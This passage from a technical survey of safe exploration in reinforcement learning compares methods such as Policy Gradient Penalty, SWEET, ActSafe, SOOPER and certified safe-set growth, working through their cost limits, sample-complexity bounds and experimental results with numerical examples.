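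This has the same form as the reward with a weight on cost, except that the weight is now 2β times the current excess. The weight doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so it drops to zero as soon as the policy is back within the limit.

In each round, the agent collects a batch of runs, estimates d from them, computes the pseudo-reward and takes one ordinary policy-gradient step. Using the same runs to estimate both the excess and the gradient introduces a bias, and much of the proof consists of bounding it.

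The price is positive only while there is an excess, which has an awkward consequence: if the limit binds, the best policy under the penalty always breaks it slightly. The ten-state environment with two hazards and a 5% limit shows by how much, using state entropy for simplicity:

| β | Hazard time | Hazard steps in a 200-step run | Price at the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4% | 18.8 | 0.88 |
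| 100 | 5.7% | 11.4 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.08% | 10.2 | 1.54 |
| Exact limit | 5% | 10 | 1.56 |

A designer who needs the limit to hold should therefore use a large β or give the algorithm a somewhat tighter limit than the real one.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, the final policy's expected entropy is within ε of the optimum and its expected violation is at most ε. The theorem requires a multiplier that solves the exact problem, which exists for ordinary cost limits whenever some policy satisfies them. It also requires that small changes in the visits correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters. Their supporting result for simple tabular policies assumes that a run can start in any state, including hazardous ones.

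The number of runs the guarantee requires grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error ε takes 64 times as many runs. Wolf and colleagues expect this to be pessimistic, and their grid-world experiments worked with batches of only eight runs.

### Grid world and cart-pole results

The grid world is a version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment, with four holes in the middle. Each step in a hole has a cost of 50, any other step has a cost of −0.001, and the average cost must not exceed zero. The agent can therefore spend at most 0.002% of its time in holes, which is close to a ban. In the cart-pole task described earlier, the cart has to stay within two units of the centre of its track, and the cost is its distance beyond that boundary.

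Wolf and colleagues compared their method with the primal-dual method after trying seven values for each of three of the latter's settings in the grid world. They counted how many policies from late in training met the limit within a tolerance, using 10,000 policies from ten seeds in the grid world and 2,500 from five seeds on the cart-pole.

| Share of late policies | Policy Gradient Penalty | Primal-dual |
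|---|---|---|
| Grid world, violation at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world, violation at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart-pole, violation at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart-pole, violation at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Cart-pole, pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The difference is large, as the theory predicts. Stopping the primal-dual method at a random late moment met the stricter tolerance about half the time. The tolerances are looser than they look, though. In the grid world, a violation of 0.01 allows the agent to spend about 0.022% of its time in holes, which is tiny but eleven times the stated limit.

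In the grid world, entropy ended up only slightly below that of an agent with no limit. Once β was large enough to enforce the limit, its value hardly affected the result, but raising it from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from about 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. The β needed to enforce the limit depends on the scale of the costs. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they used values of β about 25 times larger.

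The theorem doesn't cover the cart-pole results, because the states are continuous and the algorithm has to fit a density model to the visits. Final entropy averaged around 800 for every β from 10 to 200, but the standard deviations were above 200, so modest differences between settings would not have shown up. Wolf and colleagues compared their method with the primal-dual one and with unconstrained exploration, but not with CEM, so these experiments don't show whether their method or CEM would do better on the same task.

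### Teams of agents

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) combines coverage bonuses with cost limits to train teams of agents that also have a task. Its method, E2C, gives each agent a bonus for observations that are new within the current run. The bonus is either 1 divided by the number of times the agent has seen the observation or the logarithm of the observation's distance to earlier ones. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the cost limit, which can apply to each agent separately or to the team's total.

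In one set of tasks, simulated rovers had to gather at points of interest in groups of three or four without colliding. E2C teams earned about as much reward as teams trained without a safety limit, with about half the safety cost. In the harder tasks with more rovers, limiting the team's total safety cost worked better than limiting each rover's separately.

The headline figure, up to 50% less unsafe behaviour, compares E2C with teams that had no cost limit, so it mostly measures the effect of the limit. Comparing E2C with teams that had the limit but no coverage bonus shows the effect of the bonus. Under a strict limit in a six-rover task, teams without the bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C but did much worse at the task. In some of the other simulated games, they stood still to avoid collisions. Rewarding random actions instead of new observations gave the worst result under the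 strict limit, because the agents kept breaking the limit and the multiplier grew without bound.

So the bonus reduces safety a little but improves performance a lot, at least when the unsafe event is a collision and the alternative is standing still.

### A real robot

The only hardware experiment here used URSA, the system in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*. With it, a four-legged Unitree A1 robot learned many ways of walking from five hours of real-world data. URSA spreads its practice evenly over skills, such as different uses of the legs, rather than over states, so it is related to state-entropy maximisation but not an instance of it.

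URSA applies safety constraints both when it stores skills and when it trains the policy. It stores up to 4,096 skills and adds a new one only if the robot was in a safe state (upright) when the skill occurred. When the store is full, it drops the skill most similar to its neighbours. During training, the expected future cost must stay at or below zero for every skill. CEM uses one safety weight for the whole policy, whereas URSA uses a network to set the weight for each state and skill. As this weight approaches 1, the terms for reward and for matching the skill shrink to zero, leaving only the safety term.

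URSA's skills covered about four times as many combinations of joint angles as the skills from two other methods. With some joints or legs disabled, the robot did better using URSA than using the other methods in three of five real-world tests and five of nine simulated ones, though each real-world result comes from only two runs. The experiments tested whether the skills were diverse, reusable and controllable, but didn't measure how well the safety constraint held.

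The robot also had help that a deployed system might lack. When it left the training area, a person had to bring it back.

### Exploring in order to break the rules

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, used an exploring agent to produce constraint violations rather than avoid them. They needed examples of violations to train a controller to recognise unsafe states, and writing a program by hand to produce such examples gets harder as tasks grow.

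In the test, a point has to move around a block to reach a goal. The agent learned four skills over 4 million steps using state-marginal matching, which steers the states it visits towards a target distribution. From random starting points, all four skills hit the block often enough to provide training examples. Controllers trained on this data learned the task more slowly than those trained on hand-made examples, but had a larger and more detailed map of the safe region after 50 rounds of practice.

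The exploring agent got trapped on the block during training, so Quessy and colleagues had to add a penalty for touching the block and a bonus for reaching the goal. The agent was not purely seeking coverage, because its target distribution depended on distance from the goal. Still, the exploration objective alone did not keep the agent out of a place that stopped it from exploring.

Their experiments with hand-made examples also produced the opposite failure when there were too few examples. The controller's estimate of the safe region shrank after each failed attempt until it classified every move as unsafe and stayed at the start. Removing recent failed attempts from the training data fixed this and cut the number of examples needed in the simplest task from 125 to 25.

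### Harms the experiments leave out

All of these experiments except URSA's ran in simulation, and nearly all used hazards marked in advance. Touching a typical hazard gives the agent a cost of 1 but leaves all its options open, and the simulator resets everything at the end of the run. A limit on total cost therefore captures most of what matters about harm in these experiments, but it would capture much less if a single visit could permanently end exploration.

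In the grid world, the objective leaves out the one absorbing state, the bottom-right tile, because a run ends when the agent reaches it and the agent's estimated time there is almost zero. If the run continued, the agent would stay on that tile until the horizon, which would lower its state entropy.

The reported costs are averages over runs, and the spread in the plots is between random seeds, so rare runs with very high costs would not show. The headline results for CEM and Policy Gradient Penalty also leave out the harm done while the agent was still learning, which people would notice first in a real environment.

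## How much extra experience does safe reward-free exploration need?

CEM and the Policy Gradient Penalty method aim for a final policy within the cost limit, but the agent may exceed the limit many times before reaching one. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies a harder problem, in which the agent must learn an unknown environment without any reward while keeping its expected cost within the limit in every run. The paper's method, SWEET, provably does this. The number of extra runs it needs depends mostly on how much room the limit leaves.

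### The problem

Every run starts in the same state and lasts H steps. Costs and rewards are scaled so that their totals over a run lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows the cost of every action in every state but not the transition probabilities, so it can recognise a hazard without knowing which actions lead to it.

The agent explores first and plans afterwards, as in ordinary reward-free exploration, but both phases have a cost limit. While exploring, it must ensure with high probability that every policy it runs has an expected cost of at most τ. For planning, it receives a reward function, a new cost function and a new limit, and it must find a policy that meets the new limit and has an expected return within ε of the best policy that does.

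No agent can do this without prior knowledge, since its first run might break the limit τ. Huang and colleagues therefore give the agent a safe baseline policy with an expected cost of at most τ − κ, where κ is the baseline's slack. Engineers often already have such a policy, such as a tested rule-based driving controller. The safety margin Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve. If the limit is 0.1, the baseline's expected cost is 0.05 and the lowest achievable expected cost is 0, the slack is 0.05 and the margin is 0.1.

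*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) had already applied reward-free exploration to constrained problems. The agent first explores with any reward-free algorithm, then searches for a policy that meets the constraints. In each round, it finds the direction in which the current policy violates them most, plans against that direction using the stored data, and runs the new policy once to measure the result. The output is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds and is within ε of satisfying the constraints. The total number of runs is close to what the reward-free phase needs by itself. However, the method doesn't limit the agent's cost during exploration, so it suits a simulator better than a robot in a building.

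### The benchmark without a limit

Two successive improvements have each cut the number of runs that reward-free exploration needs without a cost limit by a factor of the horizon, H. In Huang and colleagues' units, and leaving out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the first algorithm, by Jin and colleagues, needs H³S²A/ε² runs for S states, A actions and accuracy ε. Kaufmann and colleagues reduced this to H²S²A/ε² in 2021, and Ménard and colleagues reached HS²A/ε² the same year. With 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, the three formulas give 160 million, 16 million and 1.6 million runs.

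The third rate is the best possible when ε is small enough and the environment's transition probabilities may change from step to step. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a matching lower bound for this setting. The paper also studies the easier case in which the later reward comes from a limited list known in advance. That removes one factor of S, which leaves 80,000 runs in the example, so most of the 1.6 million runs are needed to prepare for any possible reward.

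### How SWEET explores

SWEET computes a bound U(π) for each policy π to account for errors in its estimated transition table. This bound is at least as large as the error in the policy's estimated value for any reward or cost function. In a finite environment, SWEET computes U(π) from visit counts. Each state-action pair gets a bonus inversely proportional to its number of visits, and U(π) is four times the square root of the total bonus that π would collect, after some clipping. U(π) is therefore large for policies that often take rarely tried actions.

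Exploration then repeats four steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy, starting with the baseline, and updates the transition table and U.
2. It tests whether it knows the baseline well enough. If the baseline's estimated cost plus its error bound is at least τ − κ/2, the agent runs the baseline again.
3. Otherwise, it certifies every policy whose estimated cost plus error bound is at most τ. The true cost of such a policy can't exceed τ as long as the error bounds hold.
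4. Among the certified policies, it picks the one with the largest error bound for the next run. If even that bound is below a threshold T, exploration ends.

With a limit of 0.1 and a slack of 0.05, the test in step 2 compares the baseline with 0.075. Once the baseline's estimated cost is 0.05 and its error bound is 0.02, the agent can try other policies. It may run one with an estimated cost of 0.04 and an error bound of 0.05, but not one with an estimated cost of 0.01 and an error bound of 0.2, even if that policy is actually safe. SWEET certifies whole policies, whereas other methods certify individual states, building outward from those known to be safe.

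In planning, the agent maximises the estimated reward among policies whose estimated new cost plus error bound is within the new limit. Including the error bound sacrifices some reward. Huang and colleagues bound this loss by mixing the best policy with just enough of the lowest-cost policy to pass the stricter test. If no error bound exceeds u, mixing loses at most 3u/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest margin that any planning limit leaves. With ε and Δ_min both at 0.1, the error bound must fall to 0.002 for every policy.

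### Why the error bound must be concave

When exploration stops, the agent has small error bounds only for the policies it was allowed to run, but the new task may call for a policy that was never certified. SWEET can still plan for it because U is concave, which means that if the agent follows one policy in some runs and another in the rest, the error bound of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the two policies' bounds.

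Let π₁ be the policy with the largest error bound, and suppose it isn't certified. The proof compares π₁ with a mixture the agent could have run.

1. Mix π₁ into the baseline in a fraction κ/4 of runs. The baseline's estimated cost plus error bound is at most τ − κ/2. For π₁, the sum is at most 2, because each part is at most 1. The weighted average of the two sums is therefore at most τ.
2. The estimated cost of the mixture equals the weighted average exactly, while its error bound may be larger, which could push the mixture over τ. In that case, the fraction can be lowered until the error bound equals the average from step 1. In the case that matters, π₁ has the higher estimated cost, so lowering its fraction also lowers the cost, and the mixture passes the test.
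3. This certified mixture has an error bound of at least κ/4 times that of π₁. But exploration has stopped, so its error bound is at most T. The error bound of π₁ is therefore at most 4T/κ.

With a slack of 0.05, no policy can be more than 80 times as uncertain as the most uncertain certified one. Huang and colleagues repeat the argument with the safest policy in place of the baseline, which reduces the factor to about 2/Δ, or 20 in the example. They set the threshold T low enough to compensate for this factor.

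The argument would fail if the error bound weren't concave. Suppose the bound U were zero for every policy that enters a certain room in fewer than 10% of runs, and large for all others. Every certified policy might stay below 10%, in which case the agent would stop exploring and then plan a route through a room it knew almost nothing about. To avoid this, SWEET averages the bonus over actions in each state before clipping it, whereas earlier methods clipped it for each action separately.

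### The bound, with numbers

The next table gives Huang and colleagues' bounds for finite environments, again without constants and logarithms. The last column uses 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, an accuracy of 0.1, a slack of 0.05 and margins of 0.1.

| Where the limit applies | Runs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | HS²A/ε² | 1.6 million |
| During exploration only | (HS²A/Δ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²) | 800 million |
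| During exploration, with a new limit in planning | (HS²A/Δ²)(1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) | 16.6 billion |

In the second row, safe exploration needs 500 times as many runs. A factor of 100 comes from 1/Δ², because the estimation error for the certified policies must be about 1/Δ times smaller than the accuracy alone would require, and that error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The remaining factor of 5 comes from the slack.

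These figures are upper bounds. The full theorem has ε/2 and κ/16 where the simplified formula has ε and κ, and restoring those constants raises the first row to 6.4 million and the second to about 164 billion.

The paper's title is nevertheless right in the sense that the safe and unconstrained bounds grow in the same way with the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon and the accuracy. The difference is small if the limit leaves plenty of room and the required accuracy is high. With a margin of 0.5, a slack of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.001, the second row is only four times the first. "Nearly no additional" treats the margin as a constant of the environment. But halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, and a strict limit leaves little margin.

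### A coin toss does as well or better

A much simpler scheme also meets Huang and colleagues' definition of safety. Before each run, the agent tosses a biased coin. With probability p it follows an unconstrained explorer that ignores cost, and otherwise it follows the baseline. A run can't cost more than 1, so the expected cost of this policy is at most

(1−p)(τ−κ) + p,

which is within the limit when p = κ/(1−τ+κ). In the example, p is 0.05/0.95, or one run in nineteen. The explorer still needs its 1.6 million runs, so the whole process takes about 30 million, compared with 800 million for SWEET's bound.

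SWEET's bound is better than the coin toss's when the baseline is poor and the required accuracy is high. If the limit and margin are both 0.5 and the slack and accuracy are both 0.01, SWEET's bound is 8 times the unconstrained one, while the coin toss takes 51 times as many runs as unconstrained exploration. A better baseline would help the coin toss most, and the agent can find one safely.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. It starts with the same coin toss. After each exploratory run, it uses optimistic estimates of the costs and transitions to find the candidate policy with the largest margin, then evaluates that candidate pessimistically. As the estimates improve, the algorithm can run the candidate more often. It stops once a policy's pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic estimate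 of the best margin. The expected cost stays within the limit throughout. The number of runs is proportional to 1/(κΔ) and doesn't depend on ε.

Combining the two results gives a safe explorer that needs fewer runs than either result alone. In the last example, the search takes about 32 million runs and finds a baseline with a slack of at least 0.25. The coin toss can then select the explorer in one run out of three, so exploration takes 480 million runs, three times the unconstrained 160 million. SWEET's bound is 1.28 billion runs.

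No method can entirely remove the dependence on the margin Δ. Suppose everything worth learning lies behind a door, and going through it incurs a safety cost of 1, while staying outside incurs none. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can go through in at most one run in ten on average, so it needs ten times as many runs as an unconstrained explorer. The margin here equals the limit, so the factor is 1/Δ. The combined method has a factor of at most 2/Δ, plus the initial search. For an unconstrained later task, safe exploration therefore multiplies the number of runs by roughly 1/Δ in the worst case, not by 1/Δ². If the same limit applies to the later task, the agent will rarely go through the door then either, so less precise knowledge of what lies behind it is enough.

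### Learning about danger by entering it rarely

A limit on average cost still allows an occasional very bad run. With the coin toss, the agent ignores cost in one run out of nineteen and may spend that run in the most dangerous place it can find.

SWEET is more selective, but its proof relies on the same freedom. The mixture argument works because a certified policy can enter any region in a small fraction of runs, and the agent needs the data from those visits to plan for other limits later. If the agent had to avoid a region completely, it would have no data on that region, and no algorithm could plan a route through it. The agent can't learn this way when a limit must hold in every run rather than on average.

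The safety constraint may even increase total harm. In the first example, the unconstrained explorer does at most one unit of harm in each of 1.6 million runs. The coin toss lets the agent do up to 0.1 units in each of 30 million runs, or 3 million in total. About half of this comes from the baseline, which does 0.05 units of harm each time it runs. An agent that used all 800 million runs in SWEET's bound could do up to 80 million units. A limit on expected cost per run therefore makes sense for something like energy, where each run has its own budget. It gives weak protection when a cost of 1 stands for an injury and the total number of injuries over the project matters.

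The theory doesn't cover a strict ban either. With a limit of zero, the baseline has no slack, so p is zero and the agent repeats the baseline forever.

### Bounds when the agent also earns reward

Most of the newer bounds apply to agents that receive rewards while they learn, but they still help separate two requirements that SWEET combines: staying within the limit during learning and returning a policy that meets the limit exactly.

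*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies the second requirement. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, its algorithm needs no more runs than learning without a limit, up to logarithmic factors. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number of runs rises by a factor of 1/Δ² in Huang and colleagues' units, or 100 for a margin of 0.1. This matches a known lower bound for a related setting in which the learner can sample any state directly, so the factor of 1/Δ_min² in the third row of the table probably can't be avoided. The factor comes from the strict requirement on the final policy, so it applies even if nobody restricts the agent's exploration.

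Zuo and Stradi measured the first requirement by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy within the limit. They proved that when rewards can change arbitrarily between runs, any algorithm that stays within the limit in every run must, in some environment, have regret of at least about √n/Δ + 1/(κΔ) over n runs. Their algorithm matches this bound. A poor baseline therefore adds a loss that doesn't grow with n, while a small margin also increases the part that does. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes an inverse dependence on this margin as typical of methods with a safe fallback.

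*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents the recent algorithm most similar to SWEET. The agent explores safely without knowing how its user will weigh several objectives, such as speed and energy use, and later plans for any weighting. It chooses at random between the baseline and an exploratory policy, recomputing the odds in every run from pessimistic cost estimates. The guarantee covers every policy the agent runs, but the number of runs in the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/κ, so halving the slack κ multiplies it by 16.

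Li and colleagues also relax the assumption about the baseline. If the agent has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost, it can run that policy, without breaking any limit, until the measured slack is clearly larger than the statistical error. If it has no safe policy, it must find one by trial, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent then explores. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), a reward-free explorer instead faces a limit at every step. It does violate the limit, but its total violation grows at most with the square root of the exploration time.

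Slack matters even when the agent knows a lot about its environment. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies an agent that knows the transition probabilities and collects data to estimate how well a given policy would perform. The agent's accumulated performance on a safety measure must stay above a fixed fraction of the baseline's. The paper identifies a class of environments in which even an agent that also knows how noisy the rewards are can't collect the data efficiently and stay safe. Its positive results need an extra condition that excludes these environments.

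### Larger environments

A count that grows with the square of the number of states is useless for an agent that observes camera images. Huang and colleagues therefore extended SWEET to low-rank environments, in which d unknown features of each state and action determine the transition probabilities. The agent picks the best-fitting model from a finite class of models, which is assumed to contain the true one.

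The extended version takes random actions at up to two steps of each run to gather varied data. Because these could be dangerous, SWEET reserves a third of the baseline's slack for them. It acts randomly with probability κ/6 at each of the two steps, which adds at most κ/3 to the expected cost. Without a safety limit, the bound is H³d⁴A²/ε², with no dependence on the number of states. This improved on the best earlier bound for unconstrained exploration in such environments, so comparing the safe version with older methods can understate the effect of the limit. The limit raises the bound more here than in the finite case, because it adds a factor of 1/(κ²Δ²) and the part that depends on κ no longer fades as ε shrinks.

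*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for environments with known features that learns with a reward and keeps the expected cost within the limit in every run. The method follows the baseline only while its estimate of the baseline's safety is too uncertain, and the number of such runs grows only logarithmically with the total number of runs. After that, it plans with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states, whereas earlier methods with the same guarantee solve a linear programme that grows with that number. The regret still contains a factor of 1/κ, and the paper leaves open whether any method can avoid it.

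## How can an agent explore safely before it knows which states are dangerous?

SWEET and the coin toss start with a safe baseline policy and a known cost for every action. Without any such knowledge, an agent can't explore and be sure of avoiding harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which until it tries one.

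Suppose a coverage-seeking agent is in a hallway with two identical doors, one leading to the rest of the building and the other to a trap. If the agent tries the left door first with probability q, it enters the trap with probability q when the trap is on the left and 1−q when it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no rule for choosing a door can guarantee less than a 50% chance of entering the trap. The agent can stay safe by opening neither door, but then it covers only the hallway.

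Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself, which they call incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever and that the agent rules out no computable environment in advance. Because of the second assumption, the theorem doesn't cover an entropy maximiser that already knows a lot about its surroundings.

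One approach is to ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues' agent does this, and both its average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of questions fall to zero over time. The fall can be very slow, though. When n numbers describe the state, the bound on the total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), which is about T^0.95 for n = 10. The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* has no mentor but can abstain for a known safe reward. A robot halfway along a ledge may not have that option.

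The agent's other option is to use prior knowledge. This can be a known safe policy, an assumption that nearby states are similar, or a calibrated model, meaning one whose error bars contain the truth with high probability.

### Keeping a way back

Most guarantees for exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that this rarely holds for physical systems. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover on its own after a crash. They instead require the agent to preserve a way back.

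Their agent has a probability distribution over possible maps of its environment. It sets out from a home state, and at some random moment a recall signal tells it to return. A policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

Pr(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability of return accounts for the timing of the recall, randomness in the transitions, and the agent's uncertainty about the map. The agent must use the same return policy for every possible map. If the way home is on the left in half of the maps and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent gets back only half the time, even though every map has a way home.

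The criterion applies to policies because a list of safe states isn't enough. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of breaking the robot. A policy that takes the step five times has a 95.1% chance of getting the robot home, and one that takes it ten times has a 90.4% chance. At δ = 0.95, only the first policy is safe, although both use the same step.

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one position, a step east would reveal a lot of new terrain, but the way back depends on a square the agent hasn't seen yet. Four of that square's five possible heights would let it return, so the chance of return is 0.8. The agent can therefore take the step if the required chance of return, δ, is 0.8, but not if it is 1.

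In practice, the agent is more cautious than the definition requires. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. It replaces the possible maps with their average and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In the example, this raises the estimated risk of failure from 0.2 to about 0.4, so the agent takes the step only if δ is about 0.6 or lower.

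They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using real terrain data. The rover could descend steep slopes that it couldn't climb again. The table shows how much each run reduced the entropy of the rover's height map, a measure of how much the rover learned about the terrain.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in map entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
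| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety constraint can therefore increase coverage when the environment contains traps. However, at δ = 1, the rover could not explore at all.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the agent replans after every step and checks δ afresh each time. If 50 successive plans each carried the full 2% risk, the chance of still being able to return to the original home would be 0.98^50, or 36%.

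### Optimism about novelty, pessimism about safety

In several later methods, including SWEET, uncertainty about a policy's outcome makes the policy more attractive as a source of information but less acceptable as a risk. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to environments with continuous states and actions. Its agent knows the cost of each state and action but not which states its actions lead to.

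ActSafe assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe baseline policy. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that costs and dynamics change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. These assumptions let the agent fit a calibrated model, which predicts the next state with an error bar. Each episode then has four steps.

1. The agent collects all the dynamics that are consistent with its data so far.
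2. For each policy, it finds the highest expected cost under any of these dynamics. The policy is allowed only if this worst case is within the cost limit.
3. Among the allowed policies, it picks the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states and actions, using whichever plausible dynamics make that total largest.
4. It runs the policy, adds the data and refits the model.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 10, and under the plausible dynamics policy A's cost is between 2 and 7 and policy B's is between 3 and 12. The agent can't run B yet, although B is probably safe. If the data from A narrow B's range to between 4 and 9, the agent can run B in the next episode.

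As and colleagues proved that with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent can also find a policy for a given reward that is nearly optimal among those it could reach by expanding the safe set step by step. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

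The safety proof depends only on step 2, so an entropy maximiser that chose among the allowed policies would be just as safe. The proof that the safe set expands depends on step 3, and maximising entropy wouldn't necessarily collect the data needed to expand it.

In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits, while a version without the pessimism and an unconstrained explorer both broke them. On the pendulum, ActSafe covered the state space well inside the safety boundary, but it ended with a lower reward than the unsafe methods.

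For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the calibrated model with several neural networks and used the disagreement among them to estimate uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover this version. It also began with 200,000 steps of data collection that ignored safety, because an untrained network can't predict what is dangerous. After that, it violated the safety limits much less than other methods, but it still did so once in one of three tasks with sparse rewards. Its prior knowledge came from unsafe practice, which As and colleagues suggest doing in a supervised setting.

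### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, put more of the prior knowledge into a single policy. Their method, SOOPER, takes a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and uses it as a fallback during exploration. Before each action, the agent adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the fallback. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

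Suppose the cost limit is 10, the agent has used 4, and there is no discounting. The agent can take an action with a pessimistic future cost estimate of 5, but the fallback takes over if the estimate is 7. As the model improves, the estimates fall and the fallback takes over less often.

SOOPER switches to its fallback while the fallback can still keep the total cost within the limit, whereas SaGui's guide takes over after the first unsafe interaction. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the total reward lost while learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires a fallback that, from every state, incurs no more expected cost than the best policy within the limit would.

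In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then continued training on the true ones, and SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five. They also ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and met the constraint throughout.

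ActSafe and SOOPER limit cost, and both restart the agent after each episode. Their safety checks therefore allow the agent to enter a room it can't leave, provided the room has no cost. A cost limit prevents entrapment only if the designer gives the trap a cost or also requires a way back.

### Growing a certified set outward

Some methods assume instead that the agent knows where every action leads but has to measure states to find out which are safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) starts the agent in a small set of known safe states and adds a new state only if nearby measurements imply that it is safe, the agent can reach it from the current set, and the agent can get back through safe states.

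One test of this method used a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater it could enter but not leave. The rover stayed out of the crater and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck. Without the safety condition, it crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move.

Another version kept both conditions but measured the most uncertain safe state, whether or not it could extend the certified set. It was safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements. An agent that spread its visits evenly over the certified set would probably also expand it slowly, because most of its visits would be far from the edge.

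*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives a faster method called CoLSAFE-MDP. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s) and is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent gets a noisy measurement of g at each state it visits. It also knows a Lipschitz constant L, the most that g can change per unit of distance. The agent explores by repeating these steps.

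1. The agent averages the measurements near each state to get a confidence interval for g there.
2. It certifies a state s if some already certified state s′ has a lower bound l(s′) with l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h, and if the agent can reach s and return from it.
3. It lists the certified states from which one action leads to a state that might be safe but isn't certified yet.
4. It travels through certified states to the listed state with the widest interval and measures g there.

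When the list is empty, the agent measures the most uncertain certified state instead. Exploration ends once every interval in the certified set is narrow enough. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost.

The bound on exploration time is

t* ≤ D × |S| × N,

where D is the longest trip between two certified states, |S| is the number of states and N is the number of nearby measurements that narrow an interval to the target width. For a 40 by 40 grid with the noise and smoothness settings from Murali and colleagues' experiments, an error of at most 0.1 requires N = 109. A trip between opposite corners takes 78 steps, so the bound is 13.6 million steps. The real number should be much lower, because each measurement also helps to certify neighbouring states.

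Murali and colleagues ran the method on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain in which one-sixth of the states were unsafe. The method had no violations, while an earlier one based on Gaussian processes had one. Its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method. They also report nearly three times as many certified safe states, but that comparison is unreliable because their count of 1,979 exceeds the grid's 1,600 cells.

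### Where the growth stops

A certified set grows because data collected inside it give information about the states just outside. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study how far the set can grow when the agent knows which states are forbidden but not where its actions lead.

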